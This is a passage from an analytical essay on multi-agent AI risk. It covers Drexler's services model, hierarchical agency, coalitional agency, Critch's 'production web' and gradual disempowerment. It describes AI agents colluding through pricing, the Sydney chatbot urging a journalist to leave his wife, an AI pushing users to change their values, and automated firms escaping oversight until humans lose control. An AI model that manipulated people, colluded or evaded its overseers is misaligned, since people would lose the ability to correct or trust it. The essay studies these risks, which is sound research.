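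The DeepMind researchers also say that if the network began to improve its members and the connections between them, it might move quickly from general capability to superintelligence. They suggest watching for sudden jumps in what the network as a whole can do, especially if it is also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. Another possible sign is a cluster of agents that solidifies into what they call an intelligence core.

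### General models in specialised roles

The most obvious objection to both proposals is that the parts no longer look limited. In 2019 companies typically used separate systems for translation, speech recognition and image recognition. Developers now train one large model and adapt it to many tasks, which can be much cheaper. For example, if a separate system costs 100 per task, and a general model costs 500 to train and 5 to adapt to each task, the general model costs slightly more for five tasks (525 against 500) but much less for ten (550 against 1,000).

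Drexler conceded part of this four years after his report. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that one technology could provide many of them. He also thought these models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and people would probably build them.

The patchwork hypothesis has a similar problem. A leading model with a web browser and a tool for running code can now find a company's filings, extract the figures, calculate the trends and write the report by itself. As models improve, the leading ones may soon no longer be "sub-AGI". If individual models are already generally capable, general capability cannot appear first in a group of them. People disagree about where AGI begins, so it may be hard to tell when the hypothesis has stopped applying.

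Even if this objection is right, there are reasons besides differences in skill to divide labour among systems. Two copies of a general model may have access to different files or bank accounts, and they may work for firms that do not trust each other. A bank's agent can approve a payment that a customer's agent cannot, even if the customer's agent is more capable. A company may also want one system to keep its accounts and another to audit them. The DeepMind researchers defend their work on related grounds, arguing that people will need to understand groups of agents even if AGI arrives as a single system, because several AGIs would also interact.

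The assumption that the components will be narrow has become less plausible. A narrow translation program lacked the skill to break into a computer, but a general model used as a translator may have it, so the model's safety depends on its training, its instructions and the tools it can reach. Drexler's open agency remains more plausible than the collection of specialised systems he first imagined because it was designed for capable components.

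### When bounded tasks serve an unbounded goal

A system may pursue an open-ended goal even if every component has a bounded task. At the accounting software company, the agent that redesigns the pricing page finishes on Friday, and the agent that fixes bugs stops when its list is empty. But the company will keep seeking more revenue, so it will keep assigning new tasks. Over several years it could buy its rivals, acquire large amounts of computing power and lobby against regulation, even if every task it assigned had a deadline and a budget.

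Drexler accepts this possibility. He expects human organisations that use AI services to pursue resources and their own survival eagerly, even though the services would have no reason to. He denies only that a system of services must amount to a single utility maximiser. The committee with vetoes supports him, since its members' separate goals did not add up to one utility function. But a group doesn't need a utility function to harm people outside it, and members that can make binding deals may have reason to act more like one agent. Drexler does not settle when a system of services would start to behave like an agent, and he calls for further study.

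### Why Drexler is more hopeful

Drexler thinks a world of services would be safer mainly because people can inspect and change the connections between systems, even if they can't understand the networks inside them. He still expects serious dangers, since services could help criminals, produce addictive products or make it easier to build the dangerous agents he hopes to avoid. In *The Resource Frame*, he worries especially about systems that please people too well, as when social media algorithms maximise engagement and leave users addicted and polarised.

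The DeepMind researchers agree with him in part. They think a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate visible transactions instead of trying to correct an opaque mind. But they worry about markets where many owners connect their agents and no one has arranged the roles so that the agents check one another. Careful agents may lose customers there, because safety checks take time and money. Testing agents one at a time could also miss the danger. In the financial report example, better handovers made the group more capable, and no test of an individual agent would have detected the change. The researchers therefore want safeguards for groups and markets as well as for individual agents.

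They also point to a form of collusion that limits on communication would not prevent. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, by responding to what happens in the market. Drexler's proposal to give critics no memory of earlier rounds would partly address this, because they could not learn from one another's responses. A company can impose that rule on its own systems but not on agents that other firms run for profit, so a market would need a central authority to enforce such rules. The DeepMind researchers warn that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, might capture that authority.

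## The view that agents are made of agents at every scale

Drexler did not settle when a system of services would start to behave like an agent. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague, thinks researchers lack the mathematics to answer such questions. He uses the term "hierarchical agency" for cases where it is useful to describe both a whole and its parts as agents. For example, a company may be trying to take over a market while its employees are trying to get promoted, and both descriptions help predict what happens. Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, has proposed how such wholes might make decisions. Some researchers describe living things in similar terms.

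If they are right, a single AI system and the parts inside it could have different goals and go wrong separately.

### Agents on two levels

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit sets out the idea in a conversation with the AI model Claude. His examples include a corporation with its departments and employees, and a state with its citizens. He also thinks of his own mind this way. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he told Filan that he wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, drink good tea and spend time with his partner, and that he can treat each desire as a part of him with its own aim.

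Kulveit applies Dennett's test to groups, counting a group as an agent if ascribing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behavior. Claude suggested that a corporation or an ant colony would pass and a random crowd would fail, and Kulveit agreed. He admits he has no satisfactory account of what makes the difference.

A higher level in this sense need not be more powerful. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, consists of students but has only a little agency of its own. Similarly, in an orchestrated hierarchy of AI systems, the orchestrator gives the orders but is still one part of the system. The collective agent, if there is one, is the orchestrator together with everything it directs. Kulveit calls such a whole a "superagent".

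The boundaries between parts are harder to identify inside a neural network. A commenter on the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement pointed out that one can describe a three-layer network as one agent or as three agents passing messages to one another, and that training is identical either way. The choice starts to matter if the layers specialise. Suppose developers reward a network for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people, and each reward changes only the layer that handles that task. The layers would then learn different values, and the network's behaviour would be a compromise between them. Real networks specialise much less neatly, so the commenter expects them to contain a continuous spread of overlapping tendencies.

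### What a theory would need

Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that meets three conditions:

- It must use the same type of object at every level. If employees are agents in the theory, their company must be one too, so that companies can in turn form a larger agent. This is what makes the theory scale-free.
- It must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where a whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.
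- Its objects must be agents, which means that the theory must represent something like goals and beliefs.

He also wants to allow each level its own beliefs, since a company's official view of its market can differ from what its staff think. And he wants to allow an agent on one level to have goals about another level, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

Game theory is an obvious candidate because it describes agents with goals who respond to one another. But it works best for agents on the same level, such as two software companies in a price war, and Kulveit knows of nothing comparable for the relation between a company and the people in it. A commenter on his group's announcement objected that economists have applied game theory extensively to firms and their employees. They have, but their models usually represent the firm as an owner or manager who hires the worker,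 so the firm is another individual rather than a group that includes the people it bargains with.

Social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of combining preferences, does connect the levels, but only from the members up to the group. If employees vote on whether to work from home, the result is a policy, which has no beliefs and could not take part in a vote among companies. The theory therefore fails Kulveit's first condition. It also gives him no easy way to express what the company wants from its employees.

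Markets come closer, because influence runs both ways. Traders set the prices, and prices make some traders richer and others poorer. Kulveit objects that traders in these models can only trade, while real members of a group also advise one another, make side deals and sometimes sabotage the group. A market may also drive out members who think more slowly. He has also considered Cartesian frames, a formalism from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that can divide an agent into parts and describe what they can do, but gives them no goals.

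Kulveit compares the present with the time before game theory, when people knew a lot about conflict from war, gambling and board games but few expected mathematics to help. He calls his search for a theory a moonshot. The comparison shows what success would look like, but it is only a weak reason to expect success here, because many vague concepts have never had a useful mathematical theory.

### Cults, inner dictators and changing values

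Kulveit gives a cult as one example of what existing theories miss. Suppose a new member cares much more about her family than about the cult, and after two years she cares only about the cult. If asked, she says she approves of how she lives. Her utility function now agrees with the cult's aims, so under a theory based on present preferences, there is no conflict. Kulveit thinks the cult gained agency while she lost some of hers, and he wants a theory that can describe this change.

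But people also change their values when they have children or take up a profession, often without being exploited. Kulveit's interview with Filan includes the opposite case of a family that functions well and leaves its members more able to pursue their own aims. Distinguishing such a family from an exploitative group would require measuring how much agency each person has, and Kulveit has no way to do that.

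One part can also take over the whole. Some people let one ambition suppress everything else they want, which Kulveit describes as an internal dictatorship. In cancer, some cells stop cooperating with the rest of the body. An AI model might have parts like these, because developers train it towards several aims, such as being helpful and harmless. Kulveit suggests thinking of these aims as smaller systems that interact inside the model, and he worries about how the balance between them might change as the model becomes more intelligent or helps prepare its own training data.

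Kulveit illustrates the problem with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney. During a long conversation, it told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Most people took this as a plain failure of alignment, and Kulveit doesn't dispute that. But Microsoft had told the chatbot to be engaging and helpful, and the journalist presumably wanted a good story, which he got. On this reading, the chatbot faced conflicting wishes and settled the conflict in a way Microsoft would not have chosen. The weakness of this explanation is that almost any behaviour could be explained this way after the fact. Kulveit similarly concludes that if developers don't specify how a system should settle conflicts, whatever it does will be aligned with something.

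The conflict may also lie within one person. Someone who wants to stop gambling may still want to place a bet tonight. An assistant could place the bet, refuse because the person wants to stop, or try to change what the person wants. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group is especially concerned about the last option. An AI that successfully served its user might have a reason to make the user more consistent, and the group thinks this kind of pressure could be dangerous.

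Kulveit therefore wants a theory that could define a fair process of value change, or what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Yudkowsky's older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was that an AI should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit objects that this proposal has no equations. His own doesn't have them yet either, so he describes it as a research programme.

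### Why a coalition might not add up its members' values

Ngo's March 2025 proposal gives a fuller account of how a composite agent would decide. It begins with the idea that subagents could merge into a single utility maximiser, as the committee with vetoes had some reason to do.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what such a merger has to look like. Suppose that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group respects every judgement its members share. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

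U(o) = w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o)

This is a theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the conditions. Someone might object to the conclusion when, for example, two subagents have opposite preferences over A and B and can also flip a fair coin to choose between the two options.

| Option | Value to subagent 1 | Value to subagent 2 | Sum with weights of ½ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
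| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

With equal weights, the group is indifferent between all three options, although only the coin flip gives both subagents something. With any other weights, the coin flip scores lower than one of the other two. If subagent 1 has a weight of 0.51 and subagent 2 has 0.49, A scores 5.1, the coin flip 5 and B 4.9, so the group chooses A and subagent 1 gets everything. No choice of weights can make the group prefer the coin flip to both A and B, because its score is always the average of theirs.

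Ngo considers this too rigid a model of how subagents form a larger agent. The subagents would have to fix their weights and then accept whichever option has the highest weighted total, even if one of them never gets anything. Adding up reported values also gives subagents a reason to lie. If subagent 2 claims that B is worth 20, then with equal weights B scores 10 and wins. Subagent 1 can respond by claiming that A is worth 50.

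Ngo therefore asks for a decision procedure that is incentive compatible, meaning that each participant does best by being honest. The textbook example is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth 7 to one subagent and 5 to another. If both bid honestly, the first wins and pays 5. If it bid 6, it would still pay 5, and if it bid 4, it would lose the hour. The other subagent could win only by bidding more than 7, and would then pay 7 for something worth 5 to it. Ngo calls an agent that makes its decisions through such procedures a coalitional agent.

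### The price of compromise

The last column of the table shows the scores if the group multiplies the values. The coin flip scores 25 and both A and B score 0, so the group prefers the coin flip. Garrabrant has defended rules of this kind under the name geometric rationality, after the geometric mean, which multiplies numbers instead of adding them, as the ordinary average does. Simple exaggeration no longer helps, because if subagent 2 doubles all its reported values, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same.

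The product rule avoids Harsanyi's conclusion by violating the independence axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing options. A and B both score 0, so the group is indifferent between them. If each is mixed half and half with A, the first mixture is still A and the second is the coin flip. Independence requires the group to be indifferent between these too, but the product rule scores them 0 and 25.

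Breaking the axiom can be wasteful in practice. Suppose the coin lands on A. Subagent 2 now gets nothing, so the product is back to 0, and a new flip would raise it to 25. Even if each flip reduced both subagents' utility by 1, the group would flip again, since 4 × 4 = 16. It would keep flipping after every result if it scored its options afresh and ignored earlier losses. The group can avoid this waste by committing in advance to the first result, but then it depends on binding promises, as the merger into a utility maximiser did.

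The rule also needs an agreed zero. If all of subagent 1's values were 10 higher, with A at 20 and B at 10, its preferences would not change. But B would now score 100 and the coin flip 75, so the rule would pick B instead of the compromise. A natural choice for zero is what each subagent would get if the coalition broke up, but this gives each of them a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone.

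A subagent can also still gain from subtler lies. Suppose the group also has an option C, worth 4 to subagent 1 and 8 to subagent 2. If both are honest, C scores 32 and wins. If subagent 1 claims that C is worth only 3 to it, C scores 24 and the group flips the coin, which gives subagent 1 an average of 5 instead of 4. Multiplying values therefore produces compromises but not the honesty that Ngo's definition requires.

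### Markets, auctions and votes inside one mind

Ngo also approaches coalitional agency from active inference, a neuroscience theory developed by Karl Friston and others. On this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep the errors small. It can change its predictions to match the world, or act so that the world matches its predictions. In Filan's interview, Kulveit gives the example of a person who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. Their hand is empty, so they can reduce the error either by giving up the prediction or by reaching for the cup. Having a goal, in active inference, means believing something about the future and acting to make it true.

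An agent that only wanted to avoid surprises might look for somewhere dull and stay there. In the theory, "fixed priors" prevent this. These are predictions that the agent cannot give up. Evolution may have fixed the prediction that the body will stay warm, for instance, so a person in a cold place cannot get used to freezing and can only reduce the prediction error by warming up. Over the years the person also learns to expect to be wearing a sweater outdoors, and this learned prediction leads them to pick one up on the way out.

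Filan doubted that beliefs and goals are so alike. People ought to change a belief that doesn't match the world, but when they have an unmet desire, they try to change the world. Someone who predicts seeing a cup should not be satisfied with a picture of one. Kulveit answered that the brain can calculate which movements are most likely, given that the person will later be holding the cup, and that this is the same kind of calculation as predicting what the eyes will see. He says that neuroscientists broadly accept what the theory says about perception, but that the part about action is more controversial and the mathematics is unfinished.

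The theory attracts people who want a scale-free account because it expresses everything as one type of object, roughly a belief, and allows several competing models within one brain. Ngo treats these models as subagents and proposes that they settle disagreements about beliefs through prediction markets, about actions through auctions, and about values through voting.

A small prediction market could work as follows. One subagent has 60 tokens and thinks that a software release has an 80% chance of failing. Another has 40 tokens and thinks the chance is 30%. If each spreads its tokens over the two outcomes in proportion to its beliefs, the market's estimate is

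0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6

If the release fails, the first subagent ends up with 80 tokens and the second with 20. The subagent that predicted better has more influence on the next estimate. A subagent that bets against its own beliefs can expect to lose influence.

Researchers have worked out parts of this design. Logical inductors estimate whether mathematical statements are true by running a market of simple traders. In Caspar Oesterheld's bounded rational inductive agents, small agents bid for control of the next action and receive whatever reward it brings. Filan noted that the auction works only because every bidder gets an allowance, which lets a bidder try again even after a million unlucky attempts.

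Values are harder to settle, because no later event shows which subagent was right about what to want. Voting avoids that problem, but Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule can select any of three or more options and involves no chance, either one voter always decides or some voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Ngo's coalition would have to use randomness, restrict what subagents can want, or tolerate some lying. It would also have to keep its three procedures separate. Otherwise, a subagent that grew rich by predicting well could buy control of actions, then use those actions to change who votes. Nobody has shown that the procedures work together, so coalitional agency, like Kulveit's theory, is still a research programme.

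### When every part gains from joining

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, proved theorems about part of the programme. They borrowed from active inference the idea that an agent favours whatever it predicts, and represented each agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes. They defined an agent's welfare as the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs, because developers train language models to maximise this quantity on text. They asked whether several agents can combine into one so that each expects higher welfare than it would have alone.

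Suppose two parts of a chatbot influence how it replies. Both strongly favour a plain answer, but one sometimes adds a joke and the other sometimes adds a warning. The chatbot can average the probabilities that the parts give each reply, or it can multiply them, take the square root and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| Reply | Part 1 | Part 2 | Averaged | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
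| Plain answer | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91.8% |
| With a joke | 8% | 2% | 5% | 4.1% |
| With a warning | 2% | 8% | 5% | 4.1% |

Acting alone, each part has an expected welfare of −0.375, where numbers closer to zero are better. Averaging lowers both parts' welfare to −0.417. Multiplying raises it to −0.360, because a reply then needs support from both parts, so the chatbot gives fewer replies that either part dislikes.

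Lee and colleagues proved that averaging can never make one agent better off without making another worse off. Averaging amounts to picking one agent at random and letting it decide, which is bad for any agent that disagrees with the one picked. Multiplying can benefit everyone if there are at least three outcomes, but never if there are only two. For example, if the chatbot can only answer or refuse, and the parts favour answering with 90% and 60%, multiplying gives about 79%. Both parts prefer answering, so the second gains because 79% is higher than its own 60%, and the first loses because 79% is lower than its own 90%. They also found that for some groups of agents, no choice of weights benefits every member.

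These results meet Kulveit's first condition, since the parts and the whole are both sets of probabilities. They also apply to most networks, because most networks add up internal scores before turning them into probabilities, and adding those scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. But this is true however the scores are split, so we can't tell from the mathematics which parts of a network, if any, are worth calling agents.

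The measure of welfare is also open to question. In the example, each part would do even better, at −0.105, if the chatbot always gave a plain answer. Some of the apparent benefit of joining therefore comes from giving the shared favourite more often, which either part could have done alone. The measure also treats what an agent expects and what it wants as the same thing, so it can't easily represent an agent that expects something bad.

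Lee and colleagues apply their mathematical model to the "Waluigi effect", in which encouraging a friendly character in a language model also strengthens its hostile opposite. They prove that in this model, for small changes, first bringing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the friendly character alone. Whether this is good advice for developers depends on how closely trained networks resemble the mathematical model, and deliberately bringing out a hostile character has its own risks.

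### Cells, organs and computers

Biologists have long studied agents made of smaller agents. The online essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* summarises the approach of the biologist Michael Levin, who describes living things as "multiscale competency architectures", in which cells, organs and whole organisms each solve problems at their own level. According to the essay, Levin treats agency as a matter of degree and wants experiments to settle how much of it a system has. In his view, a tissue should be treated as having goals if that is the best way to predict and control it. This is close to Dennett's test, with control added to prediction.

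Some versions of the theory behind active inference define agents much more broadly, as anything whose interactions with the rest of the world pass through a boundary. By this standard, the essay counts neural networks, graphics chips and even successive generations of chips as agents. A definition that covers nearly everything cannot distinguish a company from a crowd, although one can still ask how much agency each has.

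Other researchers want stricter standards. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) cites three conditions from earlier work: an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, act on them in a way that they do not act on it, and have norms by which things can go well or badly for it. It also reports Baltieri and Suzuki's finding that the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, does not meet all three. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that complexity among the parts is not evidence of a larger agent. One would have to show that the collective renews the constraints that hold it together, has its own standard of survival, and senses and controls things in ways that the agency of its parts doesn't fully explain. A swarm of AI agents would not qualify just because its members have memory and can plan.

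Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, asks where in a system adaptation takes place. A computer has layers, from hardware at the bottom to software at the top, and normally only the software adapts. In an animal, the cells and organs adapt too. Bennett calls it delegation when the lower parts have control of their own, as when an army tells its units what to achieve and lets them decide how. He distinguishes this from only sharing out the work. A thousand graphics chips can share a calculation, but a chip removed from the group does not go on pursuing the group's goal.

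His main theorem, the Law of the Stack, concerns how much freedom a lower layer leaves to the layer above. Bennett describes a layer by a finite vocabulary of conditions that can be true or false. A policy fixes some of the conditions, and its "weakness" is the number of ways to add further conditions without contradiction, counting the case in which one adds nothing. If the policy of the lower layer has a weakness of n, the layer above has at most n conditions in its vocabulary. Each of these can be part of a statement or not, so there are at most 2ⁿ statements, and hence

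weakness of any policy in the upper layer ≤ 2ⁿ

A lower policy with a weakness of 5 allows at most 32 possibilities in the layer above it, and one with a weakness of 10 allows at most 1,024. Raising this limit therefore requires a weaker policy in the lower layer.

The proof is short and depends on how Bennett defines the layers. He assumes that each vocabulary is finite and that each layer's vocabulary comes entirely from what the layer below leaves open. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so loosening the lower layer makes more adaptability possible but doesn't guarantee it. The limit also rises very quickly, exceeding a million at a weakness of 20. A processor that never changes but can run a huge number of programs may be far below the limit, so the theorem alone doesn't show that rigid hardware holds back present AI, or that a system's parts have to be agents. To show that minimising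 free energy requires delegation, Bennett also assumes that all the futures in which the system survives are equally likely.

His account of how groups break up is easier to apply to organisations. He represents each part by the set of policies it could follow, and a group has a collective identity only if some policy appears in every set. Suppose that at the accounting software company the developers could work with weekly or fortnightly releases, the testers with fortnightly or monthly ones, and the support staff with fortnightly, monthly or quarterly ones. Fortnightly releases suit all three. If head office then bans the developers from releasing fortnightly, no schedule suits everyone, although the testers and support staff can still work together. Bennett compares this to cancer, in which some cells carry on without the rest of the body. On this account, a group can break up because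 someone has controlled its members too tightly, even if none of them wanted to leave.

### Is the top level all that matters?

A commenter on Kulveit's post asked whether the alignment of the agents at the top of the hierarchy is still what matters most. Kulveit replied that a higher level, in his sense, is not necessarily more powerful. An orchestrator's good goals don't fully determine what a company does, because the company's behaviour also depends on its owners, its customers and the agents that carry out the work. But the commenter's point is stronger where one system can start, stop and rewrite all the others, because its goals would then matter far more than theirs.

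Yudkowsky made a stronger objection to the programme of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group. The group had argued that alignment problems arise wherever two systems with different goals meet, such as an AI and its developers or a company and a government, and that these problems affect one another. Yudkowsky replied that the problem of aligning one AI with its developers is vastly harder and deadlier than all the rest and requires different skills. He thinks people turn to the other problems because they look easier.

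Kulveit answered that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how AI will develop. He expects gradual progress, in which no single system becomes stronger than the rest of the world combined and AI changes politics well before the most dangerous systems arrive. He concedes that he would be much more pessimistic about the future and the value of his work if he expected sudden jumps. Another participant who shared Yudkowsky's reaction denied that their disagreement with Kulveit was about gradual progress.

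Another reply in the same discussion doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses. Even with one developer and one AI, someone has to decide what the AI should be aligned with, and people's wishes conflict. So the problem of conflicting parts remains with only one AI, but that doesn't mean a theory of hierarchical agency would prevent the AI from pursuing goals nobody wanted, which is Yudkowsky's main concern.

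### Is the idea needed, and does it ignore size?

The commenter who asked about the top level also doubts that minds consist of agents. He thinks the idea is more popular among computer scientists than among neuroscientists, and that the first generally capable AI systems will have components and tendencies that are not much like agents. Someone who works late and then eats too much chocolate may just be tired, and describing a negotiation between an ambitious part and a greedy part adds little. Believers in subagents have to show that their description predicts better than a simpler one, by the working rule for ascribing goals.

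Kulveit defends the theory by saying he needs it to specify things as well as to predict them. Developers can already train a model to be honest by having another model judge its answers. He thinks this works because the training is fairly light, and that if developers relied on it much more heavily, the model's idea of honesty would drift away from theirs. It is reasonable to hope that a mathematical definition of fair value change would hold up better, but people can also write the wrong definition, and a powerful system would follow it as strictly as a correct one.

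Whether a system counts as aligned can depend on how it is described. The online article *a phylogeny of agents* imagines a firm that consists entirely of AI agents and can be described as a market, as a system that makes predictions, or as a single utility maximiser. Every trade in the firm might benefit both agents involved, for example, while the firm as a whole drives up prices for its customers. Someone who examined only the market would miss the harm. If several descriptions fit, a theory also has to explain which of them should guide a decision to shut the firm down.

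Another objection is that a theory with the same principles at every level will miss much of what people want to know. A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested that competition and the cost of computation determine how far ahead agents plan and how widely they cooperate. A company can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt it within ten years. Ants in a colony cooperate because they survive or die together. The commenter added that even this doesn't explain how millions of people can build a country that sends rockets to the Moon. Explaining that also requires knowing how agents at a given level of intelligence extend their values to strangers.

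A defender could answer that the same principles can give different results at different sizes, as the laws of motion do for a pebble and a planet. Ngo's markets and votes might work in a group of ten but fail in a group of a million because counting bids takes too long. But the predictions would then come largely from facts about resource limits and competition that aren't part of the theory. Kulveit's group has begun to study such limits by modelling agents that can do only a limited amount of thinking. He suggests starting with a fixed position in a board game, replacing both players with equally matched stronger ones, and seeing whether each side's chance of winning changes.

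## The view that the danger lies in processes no agent controls

People could also lose control to something that isn't an agent at any level. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), where "multipolar" means that several powerful actors exist at once. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the route, but any of them could be replaced by another walker.

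Critch suspects that, on some routes to catastrophe, fixing or shutting down one AI system or company would leave the process running. It might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete, just as talking one friend out of going to a restaurant may be harder than changing the whole group's plan.

### The production web

Critch illustrates this with a story about companies that automate themselves:

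1. Software firms sell an assistant that analyses a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, so they automate most of their own jobs.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The rest automate too, some of them up to the chief executive.
3. The most automated companies make deals fastest, and they trade more and more with one another. Those in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can soon supply everything they need among themselves. This is the production web.
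4. One company develops a version of the assistant that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of the human staff have left with generous retirement packages.
5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they pay each other in digital currencies, and regulators can no longer follow the money. Courts offer little help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.
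6. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them.
7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans can no longer survive.

No AI system in this story sets out to seize power. Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate as well, and governments demand regular reports on the companies' activities. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and grow rich, and the stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Critch attributes the shared ending to competitive pressure, which works as a control loop. A company that slows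 down to keep people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, whoever runs them.

Critch wrote all the versions himself, so their shared ending illustrates what he means by robustness but isn't evidence that real economies behave this way. One admirer, who has every researcher he mentors study the post, found its economics unconvincing. The stories assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for years if they are big enough, and customers sometimes revolt.

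### A price war has a direction but no goal

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. In his account, a market failure of this kind is explained much more by whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators than by what any particular firm decides.

An ordinary price war is a small example. Suppose two companies each sell accounting software to 1,000 customers at 50 a month, and each customer costs 30 a month to serve. Each company earns 20,000 a month. If one cuts its price to 45 and wins all the customers, it earns 30,000. The other has to match the cut, the customers divide evenly again, and each company earns 15,000. A further cut to 40 would earn the company that made it 20,000 until the other matched it, and then each would earn 10,000. Both would have lost half their profit although neither wanted this, and new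 chief executives would face the same choices.

The companies' incentives already predict the price cuts, so saying that the market "wants" low prices adds nothing. It also leads to wrong predictions. An agent that wanted low prices would try to stop the two companies from merging, because the merged company could raise prices again. Nothing in the price war does that, and the companies would probably be glad to merge. The process is stable only while its conditions last and, unlike an agent, does not adapt when they change.

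Critch's restaurant example is less clear, because the walkers share an aim. If the restaurant were closed, they would look for another, so the group might count as a weak collective agent. He accepts that one could define agents broadly enough to include such processes, but thinks the confusion would outweigh the benefit.

The distinction affects how people can respond. They can bargain with an agent or threaten it, but it may hide its plans. A process such as a price war has no plans to uncover, and an inspector who examined each company separately might find nothing wrong. Critch says that a catastrophe like the production web would have two compatible explanations, just as a living body can be explained through both chemistry and biology. In one, many agents each contributed to the catastrophe, which suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction. In the other,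 competition gradually excluded people, which suggests reducing competition or finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He thinks both remedies are probably necessary. He also says that some of these processes are good, such as a well-designed market in which private regulators compete to control AI risks.

### When institutions stop needing people

In January 2025, Kulveit and several co-authors made a broader version of the argument, which they called "gradual disempowerment". They argued that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because they depended on people, and that AI could end this dependence.

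Companies pay wages because they need workers. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army and the civil service, which gives them a reason to listen to their citizens. Culture also depends on people, though less obviously, because a society whose beliefs made its members unproductive or led them to die out would lose ground to other societies. This limits how far harmful ideas can spread. If machines do the work, a society can prosper even if its ideas are ruinous for the humans in it.

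When people lose influence in one of the three systems, their position in the others can weaken too. Suppose AI takes over most office work in a country. Wages fall, and the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies, so it has more reason to please them than to please voters, and it loosens their regulations. The companies' systems produce most of the news and entertainment, and people come to see human decisions as slow and unsafe. That makes it easier to automate the next set of jobs, including jobs in government. Voters could still demand higher taxes on the companies, but they would have to organise through media that AI dominates and persuade a state that no longer depends on their taxes or labour.

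Some of the institutions may be agents in Kulveit's sense, but none controls how the three systems change one another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single defining event. In the pathway it models, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to live. Preventing this would depend more on how society adopts AI and provides for people than on how the AI is designed.

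The evidence is mostly historical. Kulveit and his co-authors point to rentier states, which get their income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. These states support the claim about incentives, but oil wealth doesn't inevitably end democracy. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, though it was a democracy before it found any. No country has yet run without human labour, so nobody knows how far the pattern extends.

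Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Critics have mostly disputed the first claim.

### Would loyal assistants prevent it?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the main objection in an exchange with Critch in 2021. He argued that an automated company loyal to its shareholders would have no reason to maximise production for its own sake. It could automate as fast as its rivals, trade with them as efficiently, and still give its shareholders the proceeds. If the company were heading for disaster, a loyal AI chief executive would tell the board. If food and oxygen were running out, loyal systems would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must be misaligned in the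 ordinary sense.

Critch's answer was that keeping human values costs something, and companies that refuse to pay will win. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, but one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the others are 10,000 times richer, the group has grown by a factor of

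10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

The group's share of the total has fallen by about 31%, though Christiano's own rough figure was a half. On either figure, a group that spends five times the fraction of its income on itself that its rivals do keeps a large share of the world through an enormous expansion. The calculation assumes that nobody takes the group's property by force, and Christiano agreed that war and insecure property rights would be more serious threats.

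Critch replied with a more detailed story, in which a company's AI chief executive follows its board's instructions throughout. At first, the board meets with the AI regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards reach no agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach.

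Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep these checks. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps checks | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A drops checks | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

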